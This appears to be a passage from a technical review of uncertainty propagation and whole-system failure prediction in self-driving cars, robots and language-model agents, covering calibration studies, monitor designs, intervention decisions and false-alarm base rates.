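This sometimes works, which weakens the third premise, but only when the error produces a strange input. In Tempe, deleting the tracking history produced an ordinary one, because every newly detected object has no history. A distance score on the path predictor's inputs would probably have been low each time. A component that receives only the shortened track can't distinguish a new object from one that has been crossing the road for three seconds.

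Propagation methods, which pass uncertainty forward from one component to the next, could preserve some of this information. But they can't give a component information about problems in later ones. For example, the detector's inputs were the same whether or not the emergency braking was switched on.

### One network has no separate parts

A second response is to replace the chain of components with one network. Sinha and colleagues describe household robots controlled by a single network that takes in observations and outputs actions. This design has no interface between components where a tracking history can get lost, and the network's uncertainty covers everything from the image to the action.

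This removes some of the problem, but the network is still one component of a larger system. In Tempe, that system also included the brakes, the factory safety features, the one-second delay and a person looking at a phone. The network also acts many times in a row, so the problem of dependent steps applies here too. Even if its confidence in each steering command were perfectly calibrated, that would not determine the chance of finishing the trip safely.

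Uncertainty about an action is also different from uncertainty about its result. If a car can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, a network may give each option 50%, which is the greatest possible uncertainty even though both are safe. A network may also give driving straight on a probability near 100% because it has always done so, even when there is an unfamiliar hazard ahead. The collision predictor of McAllister and colleagues comes closer to what a passenger wants to know because its output concerns a crash rather than an action. Experiments are needed to determine how well an end-to-end driving model's uncertainty predicts its failures.

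### Monitoring every part

Engineers could also put an estimate on every component and combine them. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, do something like this for a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour without the driver watching the road. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the limited data, the estimated miss rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

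p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Engineers testing the whole system as a black box would need about 100,000 failure-free encounters to reach the same estimate. Knowing how the parts combine therefore reduces the testing needed by a factor of 100.

This shows that evidence about components can sometimes support a claim about a system. But most of the gain comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues justify this assumption, for a first analysis, by the fact that a camera, a lidar and a radar work differently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, something such as a parked van hides the pedestrian from at least two sensors. The failure rate is then about 0.00011, roughly ten times the estimate. A test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case, so the sensors' records would probably look just as good.

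More monitors also produce more false alarms. If each of twenty monitors raises a false alarm on 1% of trips, independently of the others, 18% of trips will have at least one. Raising the thresholds reduces the false alarms but also makes the monitors miss more real problems.

Monitoring each part separately doesn't cover the interfaces between them either. Sinha and colleagues propose research on monitors that use information from all the components to predict whether the robot will soon perform badly. In Tempe, such a monitor could have compared the object's successive positions with its predicted path and detected that the object was moving steadily towards the car's lane while the predictor repeatedly classed it as stationary.

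## Carrying uncertainty from one component to the next

If a self-driving car's detector passes on only the label "lamp post", the planner receives the same input whether the detector's confidence is 99% or 40%. In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, McAllister, Gal and colleagues (2017) proposed that every component should output a probability distribution and accept the previous component's distribution as input. Only the last component would commit to a single action. They argued that errors can accumulate disastrously even when each component stays within its tolerances, and that most research on uncertainty in driving covered only perception.

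Their example is a car approaching a junction while an oncoming car prepares to turn across its path. The perception network detects the oncoming car but misses its flashing indicator and places the car in the wrong lane. If the network passes on only its most likely outputs, the prediction component receives no sign of a turn. If the network makes the same mistake but passes on probabilities, the indicator and the turning lane keep some probability, so the prediction component assigns some probability to a turn and the planner can slow down.

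### Sampled detections in the running example

The simplest way to pass on a distribution is to draw samples from it. Suppose the detector gives one box a 70% probability of "lamp post", 20% of "pedestrian" and 10% of "cyclist".

1. The software draws 100 labels from these probabilities, which gives about 70 lamp posts, 20 pedestrians and 10 cyclists.
2. The tracker and the path predictor process each version. The lamp posts stay where they are. Suppose that 30% of the pedestrians and 50% of the cyclists enter the car's lane within two seconds.
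3. The planner receives 100 possible futures. In 6 + 5 = 11 of them, something is in the way.

If a collision has a loss of 100 and slowing down has a loss of 2, driving on has an expected loss of 11, so the car should slow down. A planner that received only the top label would calculate the expected loss of driving on as zero.

Each sample has to keep its label from frame to frame. If the software drew a new label for every frame, the object's label would switch back and forth between lamp post and pedestrian, much as the labels changed in Tempe, and the path predictor would have no usable history.

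McAllister and colleagues did not test their proposal in the 2017 paper. They wanted every component to be a Bayesian neural network because they doubted that uncertainties from other methods, such as ensembles, could be combined meaningfully. They also noted that sampling may be too slow for real-time use and left open how else to represent the uncertainty.

### A drone flying through gates

*Towards Dependable Autonomous Systems Based on Bayesian Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2022) applies the proposal to a simulated drone that has to fly through eight gates on a circular track. One of the drone's two components, a perception network, compresses each camera image into ten numbers. The other, a control network, turns those numbers into four velocities, three for movement and one for rotation.

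In the full version, the perception network processes each image 32 times with dropout on. Each of the 32 results goes to an ensemble of five control networks, so every image produces 160 predictions, and the drone follows their average. A second version also draws 32 samples and uses the same kind of ensemble, but its perception network has fixed weights, so the samples reflect noise in the image but not uncertainty about the perception network.

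The researchers moved the gates at random to make some of them hard to see. They used six tracks at each of two noise levels and flew each track three times.

| | Full version | Fixed perception weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average gates passed, smaller displacements | 19.8 | 17.7 |
| Average gates passed, larger displacements | 9.2 | about 6 |
| Calibration error of the velocities | 0.0070 | 0.0013 |

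The full version flew better, especially on the harder tracks, although 18 flights per noise level is a small sample. Its calibration error was also five times as high. Anyone who had chosen between the two designs by the calibration of their outputs would have picked the worse pilot. (The calibration test used stored images and the flights used new tracks, so the two measurements needn't agree.)

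### What a planner does with a score

Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, argue that an uncertainty score has no meaning by itself and gets one from the way later components use it. They start from a requirement on the whole system, that the cost C of its behaviour should exceed a limit c with a probability below α. They then work out what this requires of one component's uncertainty score:

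Σ_z Σ_l P(C > c | l, z) · P(l | z) · P(z) < α

Here z is the kind of situation, such as whether another vehicle is near or far, and l describes the component's output, such as whether it was right and how uncertain it was. P(z) is how often each situation occurs. P(l | z) describes how the component and its uncertainty score behave in each situation. P(C > c | l, z) is the chance of a bad result once the later components have received that output and score, so it describes everything downstream.

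Suppose the car's path predictor is right 90% of the time, the car faces only one kind of situation, and we allow at most 2% of drives to go badly. The table gives made-up probabilities of a bad drive for two planners.

| Predicted path | Uncertainty | Planner that ignores the score | Planner that slows down when uncertainty is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Low | 1% | 1% |
| Right | High | 1% | 2% |
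| Wrong | Low | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong | High | 30% | 5% |

With the first planner, 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9% of drives go badly, and improving the uncertainty score cannot change that. The second planner can meet the target. If the predictor assigns high uncertainty to a tenth of its correct paths, it must also assign high uncertainty to at least 80% of its wrong ones to meet the target. A predictor that assigned high uncertainty to every path would miss the target, because the planner would brake on every drive and 2.3% would go badly.

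The inequality is just the rule for adding up probabilities over cases. It is useful because engineers can measure the downstream term by running the later components on recorded data, and then work out how good the uncertainty score has to be.

Deglurkar and colleagues carried uncertainty through a driving pipeline with a path predictor, a planner and a controller, using 12,452 examples from real drives in Boston and Singapore. They took two uncertainty scores from the same predictor. The first measures how spread out the most likely path is, and the second how evenly the probability is divided among alternative manoeuvres. They combined each score with two planners. As uncertainty rises, one planner keeps the car further from the other vehicle, while the second relies less on the prediction and keeps the car in the middle of its lane.

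The table gives average costs in hundredths, relative to a system that has the other vehicle's true future path. Lower is better. Overall cost covers collisions, progress, lane position and effort, and safety cost depends only on how close the car comes to others.

| Planner | Uncertainty score | Overall cost | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | none | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| Keeps away | spread of the likeliest path | −0.76 | 0.38 |
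| Keeps away | choice of manoeuvre | 2.90 | −2.63 |
| Stays in lane | spread of the likeliest path | −0.49 | 7.77 |
| Stays in lane | choice of manoeuvre | −0.19 | 8.28 |

Three of the four designs that used uncertainty had a lower overall cost than the design that ignored it, but only one of those three was also safer, and the other two were much less safe. Changing the score while keeping the same planner could turn a gain into a loss, as the two "keeps away" rows show for overall cost. Nobody could have predicted these results from the predictor's calibration alone.

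A further test fed the planners every uncertainty value from 0 to 1, whether or not it suited the situation. With the planner that keeps its distance, higher uncertainty generally made the car safer but worsened its driving. A requirement that covers only safety would therefore allow a predictor that outputs high uncertainty nearly all the time. The lane-keeping planner mostly worked best at around 0.5, a value that comes from the formula its designers chose, not from how often the predictor is right.

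### Ignoring, misusing and using confidence on a runway

The other system in the study warns pilots who are about to land that a vehicle may be on the runway. A detector finds possible vehicles in images from the aircraft's cameras and gives each one a confidence. A tracker links the detections over time and estimates whether the object exists. Deglurkar and colleagues compared four trackers on Boeing's recordings of landings:

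- The baseline ignores confidence and counts how many frames contain a detection.
- The naive tracker takes each confidence p at face value and converts it to the odds p/(1 − p).
- The regression tracker uses the average and variance of recent confidences in a simple fitted formula.
- The histogram tracker looks up the same two numbers in a record of how real and false objects scored in the past.

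The naive tracker's statistical test multiplies the evidence from successive frames. Suppose the odds that a vehicle exists start out even, and the detector gives a distant but real vehicle a confidence of 40% in five frames. The odds fall to (0.4/0.6)⁵ = 0.13, a probability of 12%, although five detections in the same place are a good sign that something is there. The histogram tracker can avoid this error if past data show that a steady 40% is typical of real vehicles at long range.

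The table gives missed vehicles and false tracks as percentages of the number of real objects. The last two columns give the share of tested image brightness changes for which each error rate stayed acceptable.

| Tracker | Missed | False | Brightness range, misses | Brightness range, false tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21.7% | 4.8% | 93% | 80% |
| Naive | 28.6% | 3.2% | 22% | 0% |
| Regression | 22.7% | 7.5% | 77% | 56% |
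| Histogram | 20.4% | 7.9% | 82% | 17% |

Misusing the detector's confidences led to more missed vehicles than ignoring them, and using them well helped only a little. The histogram tracker missed slightly fewer vehicles than the baseline but produced more false tracks, and the baseline did best on both measures when brightness changed. Deglurkar and colleagues suggest that even a tracker that uses confidence may be unable to recover once the detector misses real objects or reports false ones. In a separate analysis of 12 landing scenarios, the regression and histogram trackers were less sensitive than the naive tracker to errors in the detector's calibration. A better tracker can partly make up for a poorly calibrated detector, but on this evidence it has little overall advantage over the simplest design.

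### Messages between language-model agents

In a group of language-model agents, the components are agents that pass text to each other. An agent may be confident in a summary because its own reasoning is sound, even though the messages it summarises are wrong. In *PropUQ-MAS*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) represent a run as a graph in which each message is a point, with arrows leading to it from the earlier messages that the agent used to write it. Every message gets its own point, so the arrows never form a loop, even when agents exchange several rounds of messages.

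The uncertainty r of a message v is

r_v = 1 − (1 − u_v) · Π (1 − α_pv · r_p)

Here u_v is the chance that the agent makes a mistake of its own, which any single-answer confidence method can estimate. The product runs over the earlier messages p that the agent used, where r_p is the uncertainty of message p and α_pv is the chance that the agent adopts an error in it. The agent's message is right only if the agent makes no mistake of its own and adopts none from the earlier messages. PropUQ-MAS estimates α by asking each agent how much it relied on each message.

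One of the paper's cases is a school maths problem. Four painters work three-eighths of a day, every day for three weeks, and the question is how many hours each one works. The answer is 9 hours a day for 21 days, or 189 hours. Two agents wrongly divided this by four, a third got it right, and a fourth summarised their work.

| Message to the summariser | Uncertainty | Acceptance | Factor in the product |
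|---|---|---|---|
| Maths agent, 47.25 (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Science agent, 47.25 (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Code agent, 189 (right) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.985 |

The summariser chose 47.25 with an uncertainty of only 0.10. The formula gives 1 − 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 = 0.469. This is a much better warning, although it doesn't identify the right answer. (Choosing the message with the lowest uncertainty would have done so here.)

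The formula assumes that errors in different messages are independent of each other and of the agent's own errors. It also counts every accepted message as an extra risk, even one that confirms another. If two agents, each with an uncertainty of 0.20, give the same answer and a third accepts both completely, the formula gives the third an uncertainty of at least 0.36. If the two always fail together, the risk from their messages is only 0.20. If they reached the answer independently, their agreement should usually lower the risk further.

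Liu and colleagues tested groups of four agents arranged in a chain, as three experts with a summariser, or as equals that can read each other's messages. The models had 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the tasks were school maths, medical exam questions and short programs. Propagation raised the AUROC for final answers by a median of 7% over the last agent's own confidence. With Qwen3-8B in a chain on medical questions, the AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.791 for stated confidence and from 0.754 to 0.842 for token probabilities. In a few cases it fell, for example from 0.564 to 0.541 on school maths with a smaller model.

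The paper also reports a median gain of 41% in a measure of how much rejecting the most uncertain answers helps. The percentage makes the improvement look larger than it is, because many of the starting values were close to zero, which is the score for random rejection.

The agents' reports of how much they relied on a message helped predict whether they would repeat its errors. When an earlier message was wrong, the next agent repeated the error in 5% of cases when it reported the lowest reliance and in 97% when it reported the highest. But the reports often added little to the final result. On the medical questions above, assuming that agents accept everything gave an AUROC of 0.785, compared with 0.791 using the reports, so most of the gain there came from including upstream uncertainty at all.

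### Stated confidence over runs of up to 50 steps

A single agent also passes its own earlier steps on to later ones. Lin and colleagues, whose propositions on multiplying step confidences appeared in the previous section, define calibration for a whole trajectory as

P(task succeeds | estimate at step t is r) = r, separately for every step t

Of the runs in which an agent estimates a 70% chance of success at step 10, 70% should succeed, and the same should hold at step 40. Testing this requires only the final outcome of each run, not labels for individual steps.

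They tested this with two tasks. In HotpotQA, an agent looks up articles to answer a question and has at most six steps. In ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks, it has at most 50. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in its current action and estimated its chance of completing the task. The table gives that estimate minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so a positive number means overconfidence.

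| Model and task | Runs | Success rate | Gap, early steps | Gap, late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 66% | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 300 | 72% | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 32% | +30 | +83 |

All four agents were badly overconfident late in a run, partly because successful runs end early, so the runs still going after 40 steps are mostly failures. An agent with good estimates would lower them as the steps run out, but these agents didn't lower theirs nearly enough. The late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 estimates.

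Pooling all the steps can hide this pattern because underconfidence early in a run cancels overconfidence later. For Qwen2.5-32B, a standard correction reduced the pooled error from 12.5% to 2.8% but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the signed gap between confidence and accuracy at each stage.

They also compared stated confidence with a baseline that uses only the number of steps so far. In ALFWorld, the baseline was much better at separating successful runs from failures, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for stated confidence on Qwen3.5-9B, and 0.768 against 0.293 on Llama-3.1-8B. The 0.293 means that Llama tended to be more confident in the runs that failed. In HotpotQA, most runs have about three steps, so the step count contains little information. Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs better than the step count there,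 but for Qwen2.5-32B the difference was too small to be reliable.

Lin and colleagues also used ALFWorld to measure directly how strongly the steps depend on each other. The game includes an expert planner, and they counted a step as correct if it didn't lengthen the planner's remaining route to the goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives a 49% chance that all of them are correct, but the actual share was 62%. Over 50 steps, the predicted chance was 14% and the actual share was 27%. The correlation between a step's success and an error-free run up to that point was only 0.035 under this lenient definition, but 0.395 when a step had to make progress to count as correct. The definition of an error therefore partly determines how strongly an agent's errors appear to depend on each other.

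The two small models played the 50-step game, but Gemini, the only frontier model, did just the short task. The experiments therefore don't show how reliable a frontier model's confidence remains over a long run.

### What propagation leaves out

Components can output numbers that look alike but mean different things. A detector's 80% is a probability that a label is right, a path predictor's variance is in square metres, and a distance score has no unit that a planner could use. Even two probabilities from the same agent may not combine well, because their errors can run in opposite directions. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in its individual actions was 23 to 31 points too low, while its estimate of final success ended up 42 points too high.

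A Bayesian design in which every component outputs a proper posterior would solve this problem in principle, but Lin and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents and found no agent system that implements it.

A chain that runs from detection to prediction to planning also fails to account for feedback, because it treats other people's movements as fixed before the car chooses its own. McAllister and colleagues point out that drivers and pedestrians react to the car, for instance when two lanes merge. If the predictions ignore these reactions, the possible positions of everyone nearby can spread over the whole road within 3 to 10 seconds, and a cautious planner would then find no safe path. Deglurkar and colleagues list a related limitation of their analysis, which scores each plan separately and doesn't follow how one action changes the next observation.

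Propagation also carries forward only the possibilities that some component represents. In the Tempe crash, none of the predicted paths led into the car's lane until it was too late to avoid the collision, so drawing more samples from them would not have helped.

The amount of computation depends on the method. If three components in a row each draw ten outputs for every input they receive, the planner gets 1,000 futures per frame. Passing a single set of ten samples through the whole chain keeps the number at ten but gives a rougher estimate of the uncertainty. For text, calculating the uncertainty with a formula is much faster than sampling. On the medical questions, PropUQ-MAS added about 0.2 seconds per question, whereas a method that repeats the whole run several times took 41 seconds and had a lower AUROC.

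### Why a failure probability does not settle when to intervene

Suppose propagation worked perfectly and gave the exact probability that an agent's run will fail. A monitor would still need to know whether stepping in would help. Lin and colleagues call the relevant quantity the intervention advantage:

A(h) = E[utility if the monitor intervenes at h] − E[utility if the agent continues from h]

where h is the history of the run so far. The failure probability concerns only the second term.

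Suppose an agent has an 82% chance of failing each of two household tasks. Success scores 1 and quitting scores 0. Letting the agent continue subtracts 0.3, and handing over to a stronger model subtracts 0.4. In task A, the agent has searched the wrong rooms but has plenty of steps left, and the stronger model would succeed 90% of the time. In task B, only a few steps remain, and the stronger model would succeed 10% of the time.

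| | Continue | Hand over | Quit | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.18 − 0.3 = −0.12 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0 | Hand over |
| Task B | 0.18 − 0.3 = −0.12 | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 | 0 | Quit |

No threshold on the failure probability can treat these two tasks differently. Recalibration doesn't help, because tasks with equal scores still have equal scores afterward. Chow's rule avoids the problem by assuming that handing over a task is worth the same in every case.

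In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded ALFWorld runs up to a chosen point and then tried each option from there: let the agent continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. Where the estimated failure probability was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, with both kinds of case mixed together across the whole range of scores. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

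They then trained the same kind of monitor on the same inputs, changing only the training target. Regret, the average utility lost compared with the best available action, was 0.51 when the monitor predicted failure and 0.09 when it predicted the value of handing over. This is strong evidence that the target caused the difference, at least in this game with an ideal expert.

The advantage held in a more realistic test on 300 new tasks, in which GPT-5.4 took over from the agent. A monitor trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of the tasks, and 45% succeeded. A monitor triggered by failure probability handed over 48%, and 37% succeeded. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was the same model checking its own answer.

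An intervention can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. Suppose it rescues a share r of failing runs and disrupts a share d of successful ones. If a run fails with probability p, intervening pays only when

p · r > (1 − p) · d, which means p > d / (r + d)

With r = 20% and d = 10%, intervening helps on average only if the run has more than a 33% chance of failing. If d is 40%, that threshold rises to 67%. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that warnings from a second model, acting as a critic, made agents worse on tasks where they usually succeeded, sometimes drastically. On tasks where they usually failed, the gains were only about one to three percentage points, even with an ideal critic. The paper recommends estimating r and d in a small pilot before deploying such a monitor. The pilot is still needed when a monitor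 comes with statistical guarantees. *Learn then Bet* (2026), for example, offers guarantees about false interventions and detection, but the effect of an intervention on the rest of the run depends on the application.

The timing of a handover also matters. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models' confidence in that action averaged about 85%. The agent later undid the damage in roughly 60% of these runs, but no more than 10% ended in success, mostly because the agent had used up too many steps. A monitor that waits for the estimate of final success to fall would often act too late for a handover to help.

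Most systems don't collect the data needed to estimate the intervention advantage, because ordinary logs record only the result of the action taken. Zhang and colleagues could try all three options from the same point because a text game can be restarted there. Developers of a self-driving car would need a simulator for this, and the estimates would be only as good as its model of how other road users respond.

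## Predicting failures of the whole system directly

Developers can also predict failures from records of when the whole system failed, without using the confidence of individual components. They collect recordings of past runs, label each one by whether a failure followed, and train a classifier to predict the label. The simplest version treats the system as a black box, so the classifier gets data such as camera images, speed and steering angle, but nothing from inside the driving software. Training on failures of the whole system avoids the main problem with component estimates, because the records include failures that began in the detector, the brakes or the timing between them.

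### Where a driving model disagrees with people

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, built an early predictor of this kind. Their driving model was a single network that turned camera video into a steering angle and a speed. The researchers ran it only on recordings of people driving in Switzerland, so it never controlled a car. They counted a failure whenever its output differed too much from what the driver did, for example by 10 degrees of steering or 5 km/h. A second network learned to predict whether a failure would occur within the next two seconds.

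They split about 150,000 video sequences into three equal parts, one for training the driving model, one for training the failure predictor and one for testing both. The predictor needs separate training sequences because the driving model makes unusually few errors on the ones it was trained on.

In the test, a person took over in the scenes that the predictor rated most hazardous. For the same amount of manual driving, this prevented more failures than taking over at regular intervals or when the driving model's uncertainty, estimated with Monte Carlo dropout, was highest. With people driving a quarter of the time, the reported safety gain over regular intervals was 19% under the strictest definition of failure (5 degrees or 2 km/h) and 154% under the loosest.

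Disagreement with a driver is a questionable measure of failure. The model failed often at intersections, partly because it had no information about where the driver was going. If it steered left and the driver turned right, that counted as a failure even if both were safe.

*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang, 2019) describes a similar predictor that uses saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the driving network. At small steering angles, this predictor caught 42% of the large steering errors, compared with 18% for one that used the camera images. At the largest angles, each caught 68%.

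### Driver takeovers in BMW's test cars

A takeover, in which the driver or a safety mechanism intervenes and ends automated driving, is closer to a real failure. For *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020), Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues obtained recordings of takeovers from BMW because no public collection existed. Their network used data on the vehicle's state and the number of detected objects, from up to ten seconds before each takeover. It predicted takeovers up to seven seconds ahead with over 80% accuracy.

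Their follow-up, *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2020), adds a network that processes camera images. This network recognises generally difficult situations, such as crowded intersections, several seconds in advance, while the vehicle-state network detects sudden braking or swerving just before a takeover. The system averages their two failure probabilities. On 14 hours of automated driving, it predicted failures seven seconds ahead with over 85% accuracy, but raised false alarms for 20% of the sequences that did not lead to a takeover.

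*New early warning system for self-driving cars*, a press release from the Technical University of Munich, gives the number of takeovers as about 2,500. In it, Eckehard Steinbach, whose group did the work, says that "we completely ignore what the car thinks".

In the Tempe crash, the sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so an alarm seven seconds ahead could only have been based on the type of road or traffic, not on her. This kind of monitor is probably better at recognising places where the car tends to perform badly than particular hazards.

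### False alarms when failures are rare

Whether a 20% false-positive rate is tolerable depends on the base rate, the share of sequences that precede a takeover. In the BMW data it was probably about half. The 14 hours of data are more likely to be selected clips than continuous driving, because 2,500 takeovers in 14 continuous hours would mean one every 20 seconds. Ten-second clips from before each takeover, plus as many clips of ordinary driving, would total 13.9 hours. If there were equal numbers of both, 85% accuracy with a 20% false-positive rate implies that the system caught 90% of takeovers.

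If π is the base rate, the share of alarms that are right is

π × 0.9 / (π × 0.9 + (1 − π) × 0.2)

Suppose a car in ordinary use needs one takeover per hour and the monitor makes a decision every ten seconds. Only one of the monitor's 360 decisions each hour should be an alarm, so π is 1/360.

| Base rate | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all clips, as in the test | not applicable | 82% |
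| One takeover per hour | 72 | 1.2% |
| One takeover per 100 hours | 72 | 0.01% |

With one takeover per hour, the driver would get an alarm about every 50 seconds, and only one in 80 would be right. To make half the alarms right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 20% to 0.25%. The problem gets worse as the car improves, because there are fewer failures to catch and just as many false alarms.

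This calculation somewhat overstates how disruptive false alarms would be for a driver. False alarms probably cluster, such as several in a row at one busy junction, and some will occur where extra attention is worthwhile. Many more false alarms are also acceptable if the car only slows slightly after each one than if it hands control to a person.

Developers can raise the base rate by running the monitor only in situations where takeovers are common. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) analyses 1,887 episodes in which a car using driver assistance was closing in on the vehicle ahead. The assistance disengaged in 308 of them, or 16%. At that base rate, if a monitor still caught 90% of disengagements and raised false alarms in 20% of the other episodes, 47% of its alarms would be correct. However, it would miss every failure that began in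 a different situation.

### Uncertainty as a failure predictor

In one comparison, uncertainty estimates did better than monitors designed to predict failures. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested both on a simulated car that had to stay on a track. The test included 265 failures caused by bad weather, darkness or faults deliberately introduced into the driving network. Each monitor raised an alarm when its score exceeded a threshold set during normal driving in sunny weather.

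One rival, SelfOracle, uses a network that has learned to rebuild familiar camera images and treats a poor reconstruction as a warning. The other, ThirdEye, uses maps of where the driving network directs its attention. The main measure was F₃, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are right) with recall R (the share of failures caught) and gives more weight to recall:

F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R)

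The table gives averages over all conditions, for warnings one to three seconds ahead.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Alarms that were right | F₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 94 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 90 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 76 |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 66 |

The ensembles were clearly the best. Dropout caught more failures than either of the other two methods, but it raised so many false alarms that its F₃ score was about the same as SelfOracle's.

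These results are weak evidence about a car with many components. The driving system was a single network that steered at a constant speed, and a failure meant leaving the track. The component was therefore nearly the whole system, and uncertainty about the steering was also uncertainty about whether the car would stay on the track. Grewal and colleagues left systems with several modules to future work. Also, neither rival method was trained on recorded failures. Hecker and colleagues did train their predictor on recorded failures, and it beat dropout, though also on a single network.

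Uncertainty is less dependable in a realistic setting, even for predicting the failures of one component. In *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained an ensemble of five networks on data from one intersection to predict whether each road user would go straight, turn left, turn right or stop. The ensemble's uncertainty separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of about 0.91. The AUROC was just as high at an unfamiliar intersection in Bulgaria, but fell to 0.79 at one in the United States.

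The result also depended on the prediction algorithm. On a scale where 0 is random filtering and 1 is perfect, uncertainty scored 0.68 to 0.92 at filtering out the bad paths of an algorithm called Trajectron++. It scored only 0.23 to 0.39 for PGP, a more elaborate algorithm that groups its sampled paths into clusters. The clustering may distort the spread from which the researchers calculated uncertainty. They conclude that uncertainty is promising for this purpose "but should be used with caution".

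### Robots that have few failures to learn from

Collecting failures can damage a robot or its surroundings, so some monitors learn only from successful runs. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, developed one called FIPER for robots whose control network generates a short sequence of actions at a time. FIPER combines two scores:

- Novelty of the observation. A network learns to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights, using only observations from successful runs. On unfamiliar observations the copy tends to be poor.
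- Uncertainty about the action. The control network generates many possible action sequences, and FIPER measures their entropy. It avoids variance, which is high whenever two equally safe routes lie far apart.

FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores have been high over a short period. Across five tasks, including folding a rope and pushing a chair, it caught 91% of failures and let 65% of successful runs pass. Raising an alarm when either score was high caught every failure but let only 5% of successful runs pass. Requiring both greatly reduces false alarms, but if the robot failed in one run out of 20, only 12% of FIPER's alarms would be right.

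Conformal prediction limits how often FIPER raises a false alarm on familiar, successful runs, but not how often it misses a failure, because that would require examples of failures. The results above also use a type of threshold that the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover. With a type that it does cover, FIPER caught 72% of failures and let 84% of successful runs pass.

Researchers still disagree about whether to train on failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does not train on them, and combines a Mahalanobis distance with a check on whether successive action plans agree. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses both successful and failed runs, and trains a second network to predict the consequences of a proposed action before the robot carries it out. *SAFECAST* (2026) adds runs with altered images and instructions to a monitor's training and calibration data, which made the monitor more reliable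 under distribution shift.

### Tests on systems with several parts

The most relevant comparisons use driving systems that have separate modules. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested four such planners. UniAD, for example, has jointly trained modules for detection and tracking, motion prediction, and planning. Their monitor learns to predict whether a plan will lead to a collision, using the planner's internal features, the planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. It had a higher AUROC than a deep ensemble for all four planners on recordings of real drives. Xiong and colleagues explain that uncertainty in such planners reflects how ambiguous a path is rather than how likely a collision is.

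They also let the monitor stop the car in a simulator, which cut UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. The scenarios were all designed to be dangerous, so the test doesn't measure how often the car would stop unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. The base rate also affected precision. At a threshold that caught half of all collisions, 95% of UniAD's alarms were right in the simulator, where half the samples were positive. On real recordings, 47% to 63% of alarms were right across the four planners.

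Cheng, Briand and Xie (*EvoEye*, 2026) compared monitors that read one module with a monitor that reads all the modules. They ran Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator and trained each monitor to predict a collision within three seconds. The table gives each monitor's AUROC in two scenarios, cars cutting in on a highway and an intersection without a protected turn.

| Input to the monitor | Highway | Intersection |
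|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.826 | 0.957 |
| Prediction | 0.786 | 0.960 |
| Planning | 0.842 | 0.937 |
| Control | 0.797 | 0.932 |
| All four modules | 0.872 | 0.965 |
| Camera image only (SelfOracle) | 0.782 | 0.903 |

Using every module helped, but only slightly at the intersection. With stricter thresholds, the monitor that used only the prediction module had slightly better average scores than the full one, although the highway results varied a lot between training runs. Most of the advantage over SelfOracle seems to come from training on collisions. The single-module monitors were also trained on collisions and did not use the module's own uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't directly compare component confidence with a whole-system monitor.

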